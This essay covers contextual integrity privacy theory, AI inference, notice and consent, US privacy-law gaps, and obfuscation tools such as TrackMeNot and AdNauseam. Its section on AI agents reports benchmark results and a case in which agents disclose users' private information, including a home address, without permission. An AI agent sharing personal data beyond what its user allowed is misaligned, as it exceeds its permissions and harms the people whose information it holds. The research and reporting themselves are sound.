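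Researchers who want to predict political views often start by collecting everything they can from the social media profiles of people who state their party, then apply the patterns they find to people who do not. Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare this to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The researchers use these data without first explaining why they should reveal a person's politics.

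Developers then need examples with known answers to train the model. In one well-known study, researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy", and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours in their Instagram photographs. A clinician diagnosing depression would also interview patients, examine them and take a medical history. Other projects base one guess on another. They use a phone's motion sensor to infer how someone is walking, and the walk supposedly indicates an emotion, so errors in the first guess carry over to the second.

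The last stage is evaluation, where a high accuracy score can hide these weaknesses. If a model gives someone an 80% chance of having a trait, a cut-off of 79% puts them in the category and a cut-off of 81% leaves them out. Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast such work with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from a database that structural biologists had been building since 1971, with a well-developed theory of what they were measuring.

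This is a strong argument against the claim that AI can infer everything from everything, but a model can damage privacy even if its inferences don't meet scientific standards. An advertiser needs only a correlation that increases sales. An insurer who wrongly concludes from someone's photographs that they are depressed can still refuse to cover them. And some inferences are accurate. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that AI poses an unprecedented challenge to privacy regulation even if the nihilists exaggerate it.

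Contextual integrity might seem to have the same weakness, since the type of information is one of its five parameters. A supermarket may properly record what a customer buys and then infer from the purchases that she is pregnant. Engelmann and Nissenbaum answer that regulators can also use the other four parameters. A rule could limit what a supermarket, acting as a supermarket, may do with purchase records, whatever its software can infer from them. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, already partly does this by specifying who may receive health information, in what capacity and for which uses. Any new limits would have to promote the purposes of the context, as existing norms do.

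The answer doesn't require proof that AI is bad at inference, so it would still hold if the technology improved. But it depends on enforcement, and a supermarket can draw its conclusion without outsiders ever learning that it did.

### Testing AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, make Nissenbaum's parameters a practical problem for engineers. An agent with access to someone's email, calendar and notes holds information from many contexts at once and must decide which of it to share. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a *Guardian* report from September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse had given out a user's home address without permission, sending a buyer to his house. A home address isn't secret, and sellers often give theirs to buyers, but the transmission principle was violated because this user hadn't agreed to share his.

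In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) built AgentCIBench, a test of such decisions. Each of its 117 scenarios has a simulated set of personal apps, an everyday request, a recipient, and lists of what the agent must include and leave out. In one, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies while a shopping list that also contains personal items is open. The scenarios cover three common failures: including private items that appear next to the relevant ones, sending everything when a request is vague, and sending one person what is suitable only for another.

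Twelve of the fifteen agents leaked something in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Agents that were better at the task were not reliably better at avoiding leaks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. These figures overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because a search program had kept scenarios in which other models did the task and leaked. Goel and Gurevych therefore treat them as a ranking of the agents. Simple countermeasures reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points, counting only the tasks that agents attempted, and also improved performance.

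Another test, CIMemories (2025), examines chatbots that remember earlier conversations. It uses invented people with more than 100 personal attributes each, and each attribute may be necessary for some tasks but inappropriate to reveal in others. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported its main results on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*). As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of attributes that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different facts each time. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

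Some researchers doubt that such tests and tools apply the theory properly. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) builds on a critique by Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu, who argue that work on language models often uses the vocabulary of contextual integrity but neglects its principles. Developers take fixed norms from laws, surveys or their own judgement, and treat privacy as keeping listed items out of a text. But laws may differ from what people regard as right, and a survey of individual preferences may miss what a society has reason to protect.

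This criticism applies only partly to AgentCIBench, because its scenarios vary the recipient, so the same fact can be acceptable in one message and a leak in another. But each scenario comes with a list of what to withhold, which agents cannot challenge. Two human annotators agreed closely with the automatic scoring, but they checked the scores for each output, not whether the norms were justified. Like the 2006 logic, the test covers how to detect a breach but not how to evaluate it afterward. This omission matters little when an agent puts a medical appointment in an email to a colleague, but much more when people disagree about what the recipient should know.

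### Who is the sender when an agent acts?

Google has taken up the theory too. *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*, CPDP's programme page for a Google workshop, presents the theory as both a curriculum for teaching agents social norms and a benchmark for their behaviour. In 2026 Google also issued a technical report, "Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security: A Contextual Angle". Michael and Roesner's reference list includes Nissenbaum and Roesner among the report's more than 60 authors, so the report cannot be read as a statement of Nissenbaum's own views.

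In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) describe three unsolved problems. It is hard to determine which data a request in ordinary language requires. Information from one task can contaminate an agent's reasoning about another. And developers must decide how much access to give an agent before anyone knows what it will need. They consider contextual integrity a natural fit for these problems, but an agent may also delegate work to other agents. Someone who asks for a trip may know only the agent they deal with, even though it passes their name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's.

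Nissenbaum discussed agents with Shvartzshnaider and Apthorpe on the opening panel of the PrivaCI symposium, held at the University of Illinois on 24 and 25 June 2026. The published account gives the views of the panel and the audience collectively. A recurring concern was that the word "agent" obscures who is acting and whose interests the software serves. People may think an assistant is independent when a company controls it and profits from what it does. This makes it harder to identify the sender and recipient of an information flow and who is accountable for it.

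Participants saw an advantage in a theory based on information flows and community norms, since individual consent offers little help when an agent acts with broad permissions. They also suggested that agents may require new ways to map flows and identify transmission principles. Elsewhere at the symposium, some people questioned whether contextual integrity was sufficient for interconnected systems. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that researchers developed contextual integrity and other basic concepts for bounded, predictable systems and must now rethink them. That seems too sweeping, because contextual integrity began with doctors, friends and neighbours, whose behaviour is also unpredictable. Attribution is the harder problem, because the theory requires a sender and a recipient in known roles, and a chain of agents may leave both unclear.

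## The limits of consent and the case for obfuscation

### Why a better privacy notice does not help

Most websites publish a privacy policy and assume that anyone who keeps using the site has agreed to it. This practice, called notice and consent, appeals to people who think of privacy as control over information. It also suits a free market, where informed customers can decide whether a service is worth what they give up for it, including personal data.

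By 2011 even some industry leaders and business-friendly regulators admitted that notice and consent was working badly. Reformers proposed shorter policies, like nutrition labels, and wanted companies to ask people to opt in rather than leave them to opt out. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, called the search for short, clear policies futile because of a "transparency paradox". A notice that covers every recipient, condition and exception is too long to read and too technical to understand, but a short one leaves out the details that might change someone's mind. A user can understand the sentence "We share some data with partners" and still not know whether a partner is a payment processor or a data broker. In online advertising, firms and techniques change so often that even a complete notice would soon be out of date.

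Nissenbaum has answered the objection that patients routinely consent to surgery they barely understand. She replied that they rely mainly on surgeons' training, licensing boards and a system meant to help them recover, and much less on the consent form, whereas online, consent is the only protection. In a 2021 podcast interview, Voices of VR's *Primer on the Contextual Integrity Theory of Privacy with Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum*, she complained that consent leaves the whole decision to "the least capable person", the one whose data is at stake. She would rather have the norms of each context limit what a company may ask for.

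According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, her theory has become perhaps the leading one among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science, but American state privacy laws still largely rely on notice and choice.

### What other people's consent reveals

Even a perfect notice would leave another problem, which Nissenbaum and Solon Barocas described in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. The retailer Target found distinctive patterns in the purchases of customers who had joined its baby-shower registry, then looked for the same patterns among its other customers. Staying off the registry did not protect women who had never told Target they were pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people who disclose something make the choice for everyone who resembles them. As the group that consents becomes more representative,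 refusing to consent protects people less.

They found anonymity equally disappointing. A company that promises anonymity usually means that it doesn't store names. It may still give each browser a permanent number, recognise the browser on every visit and decide which offers to show it. Leaving out names makes it harder for a stranger to use the records to track someone down, but it doesn't change how the company itself treats that person.

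A longer version, *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014), is a chapter of *Privacy, Big Data, and the Public Good*, which Nissenbaum edited with Julia Lane, Victoria Stodden and Stefan Bender. The book is about how researchers can get access to large collections of personal data while protecting the people in them, and its contributors include lawyers, economists and statisticians. Barocas and Nissenbaum wanted to keep consent, but on the model of medical research, where an ethics board must approve a risky study before anyone asks a patient to sign.

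### Gaps in American privacy law

The United States has separate privacy laws for health, finance and other sectors, which should suit Nissenbaum's context-based theory of privacy. But Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen (2023) show in *The Great Regulatory Dodge* that companies often escape these laws.

HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers insurers and most doctors and hospitals. Fertility apps record menstrual cycles, body temperature and pregnancy tests, but the law usually doesn't protect someone who downloads one directly. Even if the company counts as a health care provider, the law covers only providers that send health information electronically for billing or similar administrative purposes, which these companies generally don't do. Nissenbaum and colleagues call this a scoping dodge. The Federal Trade Commission can still hold such a company to its own promises. In 2021 the app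 Flo settled allegations that it had shared health information with Facebook, Google and others after promising to keep it private. So a privacy policy has some use even if no customer reads it, though the company can change what it promises.

Payment apps are an example of an exception dodge. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers them, and it requires financial companies to notify customers and let them opt out before sharing their data with most outside firms. But it exempts sharing between companies with the same owner. This exemption made sense for a bank and its insurance arm, but it now allows Google Pay to pass payment data to the other businesses of Google's parent company, including advertising.

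These rules depend on what kind of company holds the data, or who owns it, when they should depend on what the flow of information does. For example, an Illinois law on biometric data exempts financial institutions, and universities count as financial institutions because they administer student loans. DePaul University therefore defeated a lawsuit over the software that monitored its online exams.

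A single law for all sectors would close some gaps, but the European and Californian versions still depend heavily on consent. Nissenbaum and her colleagues prefer a general law that sets a standard based on contextual integrity. Agencies would write detailed rules for common cases, and judges would apply the standard to new ones. Nissenbaum and her colleagues concede that companies would find such a standard less predictable. Judges would also have to choose between norms when people disagree about them, which is the difficulty James Rule found in the theory of contextual integrity.

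### What obfuscation is

Laws take years to pass, and Nissenbaum also wanted something people could use in the meantime. Her book with Finn Brunton defines obfuscation as the "addition of ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to interfere with surveillance (quoted in Powles, 2015, *Obfuscation*, a review for *The Guardian*). Their model is chaff, which aircraft scatter so that an enemy's radar picks up many false echoes as well as the real one.

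Obfuscation usually leaves true information in place and surrounds it with other material. An observer can read everything and knows who it came from, but can't easily tell which parts are genuine. Encryption instead makes a message unreadable to outsiders, and anonymity leaves it readable but hides who sent it. Simple lying replaces a true answer with a false one, for example when someone enters a false birthday on a form.

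### TrackMeNot, AdNauseam and Adnostic

In 2006 AOL released the search histories of 650,000 users, and at least one could be identified from her searches alone. The US Department of Justice had also demanded search records from Google, which resisted, while AOL, Yahoo! and Microsoft complied. That August Nissenbaum and the computer scientist and artist Daniel Howe released TrackMeNot, a free extension for the Firefox browser. It works as follows:

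1. The extension takes an initial list of search terms from the web.
2. It sends them to search engines in the background, at irregular intervals.
3. It reads the results and picks out new terms to replace those it has used, so that each user's list develops differently.
4. It watches for the user's real searches and imitates the technical details that the browser sends with them.

The search engine's log then mixes real queries with what TrackMeNot's makers call "ghost" queries. Howe and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Trackmenot*, counted more than 350,000 downloads of TrackMeNot in its first three years.

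AdNauseam, released in 2014, applies the idea to advertising by hiding the advertisements on a page and clicking on them in the background. An advertising network normally treats a click as a sign of interest, but someone who seems interested in mortgages, motorcycles and nappies is as hard to target as someone who never clicks.

Adnostic took a more cooperative approach. Nissenbaum designed it with Barocas, Vincent Toubiana, Arvind Narayanan and Dan Boneh, and they presented it in 2010. The browser keeps the record of a person's interests on their computer. The advertising network sends several advertisements and the browser chooses which to display, so advertisers can reach likely customers without a central profile. But Adnostic requires advertising networks to change how they work, whereas anyone can install TrackMeNot without permission.

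### How a classifier removes the decoys

Suppose a woman makes 20 searches in a week and TrackMeNot adds 180 decoys. If the search engine can't tell them apart, any query in her log has a 10% chance of being real. Now suppose it trains a classifier to separate real queries from decoys, and the classifier catches 95% of the decoys but wrongly discards 10% of the real searches. That leaves 18 real searches and 9 decoys, so the chance that a remaining query is real rises to 67%. Adding more decoys helps less the easier they are to recognise, and wouldn't help at all against a classifier that caught every one, because only her own searches would remain.

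Critics raised this problem almost immediately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called TrackMeNot "wholly ineffective" and referred readers to objections by Bruce Schneier. Schneier had also pointed out that anyone looking for a particular search could still find it in the log. Zimmer (2006) reports in *trackmenot firefox extension obfuscates your search history* that the makers soon released a version that let users edit the word lists and varied the length of the decoys.

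Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested it more formally. They treated 60 people from the AOL logs as if they were TrackMeNot users and gave standard classifiers a short history of each person's earlier searches. On average, the classifiers identified about half of the real queries and mistook almost no decoys for real ones. For the woman in the example, they would have picked out about ten real searches and almost no decoys.

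Nissenbaum and two colleagues published a redesign the next year in *TrackMeNot* (2011), where they acknowledged that the first versions gave no strong guarantee of privacy. The new version modelled search queries more carefully and kept cookies and clicks from giving the fake queries away. Existing methods for detecting automated searches failed to spot it. But those methods look for signs of a machine, and an attacker can also look at what the queries are about. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) describes an attack that grouped queries by meaning. Because a person's searches tend to return to the same subjects, the grouping separated a "nontrivial subset" of them from the fake ones.

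*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) compared TrackMeNot with a rival way of producing decoys. The TrackMeNot test used 1,392 queries, including 390 decoys, and the rival's test used 370, including 122 decoys. The classifier was less accurate against the rival, but this may partly reflect the different proportions of decoys. Labelling every query "real" would have been 72% accurate in the first test and 67% accurate in the second.

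The main question about AdNauseam is whether advertising networks discard its false clicks. In a test published by *MIT Technology Review* in January 2021, Google's filters missed some of them, and Google charged the advertiser and credited the website. Even so, Google could have built a useful profile from the user's other activity.

### The ethical case

*Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest* (2015), by Brunton and Nissenbaum, bases its defence of obfuscation on unequal power and knowledge. Companies and governments can see what people do online, but people can't see what happens to the data or negotiate the terms, and many can't realistically stay away. Brunton and Nissenbaum compare obfuscation to the "weapons of the weak", a phrase the political scientist James Scott used for the foot-dragging and feigned ignorance of peasants who could not openly rebel. The defence does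 not cover powerful users of obfuscation, such as a corporation that buries an opponent in irrelevant documents.

A decoy search is meant to mislead, so the charge of dishonesty is partly fair. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that obfuscation needs a justification, and find one in its aims and in how the other side collects data. Their argument is more convincing when the target is a search company that profiles people without meaningful consent than when AdNauseam automatically clicks on ads. Many advertisers pay by the click, and a small shop that pays for a false click has little more power than the person who installed the software.

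Critics also called TrackMeNot a waste of bandwidth, as Howe recalls in *Surveillance Countermeasures*. A text query uses little bandwidth compared with a video, and whether that bandwidth is wasted depends on how much the user's privacy is worth. But if everyone sent nine decoys for each real search, as in the example above, search engines would have to handle ten times as many queries.

The free-riding objection is that obfuscators use services that other people support by giving up their data. Brunton and Nissenbaum ask whether everyone else is free to use the same tool, and whether its use leaves them worse off. Anyone can install TrackMeNot, though its effect on other people is harder to judge. A few users do almost no harm to the rest, but if most people obfuscated, websites that depend on targeted advertising might start to charge. Adnostic would partly address this problem by letting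 such websites keep their advertising without the tracking.

As for ineffectiveness, the published attacks are good evidence that TrackMeNot doesn't reliably hide a person's interests from a determined search engine. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that success depends on the goal. Obfuscation may only need to "buy time", make profiling more expensive or register a protest. Those are reasonable aims, but a user who expects secrecy could take risks because they overestimate the software's protection.

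### Removal from the Chrome store

In January 2017 Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome Web Store, citing its rule that an extension must have a single purpose that is clear to users. The makers replied that AdNauseam's single purpose was to resist surveillance by advertising networks, and they suspected that Google was protecting its business. Chrome also began to treat the extension as malware, which stopped people from installing it by other routes.

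TrackMeNot's makers describe a similar dispute. Google emailed them on 12 May to say that the extension broke store rules, for instance by describing its functions inaccurately, and gave them two weeks to fix it. But Google blocked the extension the next day and told users that the software contained malware. Whether or not either decision was justified, people who use Google's browser depend on the company to allow extensions that obfuscate the data it collects about them.

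### Dissent under AI surveillance

In July 2025 Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press interviewed Nissenbaum about protecting privacy and dissent, and about how the ideas behind TrackMeNot and *Obfuscation* apply at a time of rising authoritarianism and powerful AI.

Dissent is a harder case for obfuscation than advertising. An advertiser wants a reliable picture of someone's tastes, which enough noise can spoil. A police force looking for people who searched for a banned organisation needs only one query, and, as Schneier objects, thousands of decoys don't remove it. The searcher might claim that the software sent it, but that helps only if the police are willing to believe it. A language model can write decoys that follow a believable train of thought, which would make grouping queries by meaning less useful for spotting them, but the police can use a similar model to search the log.
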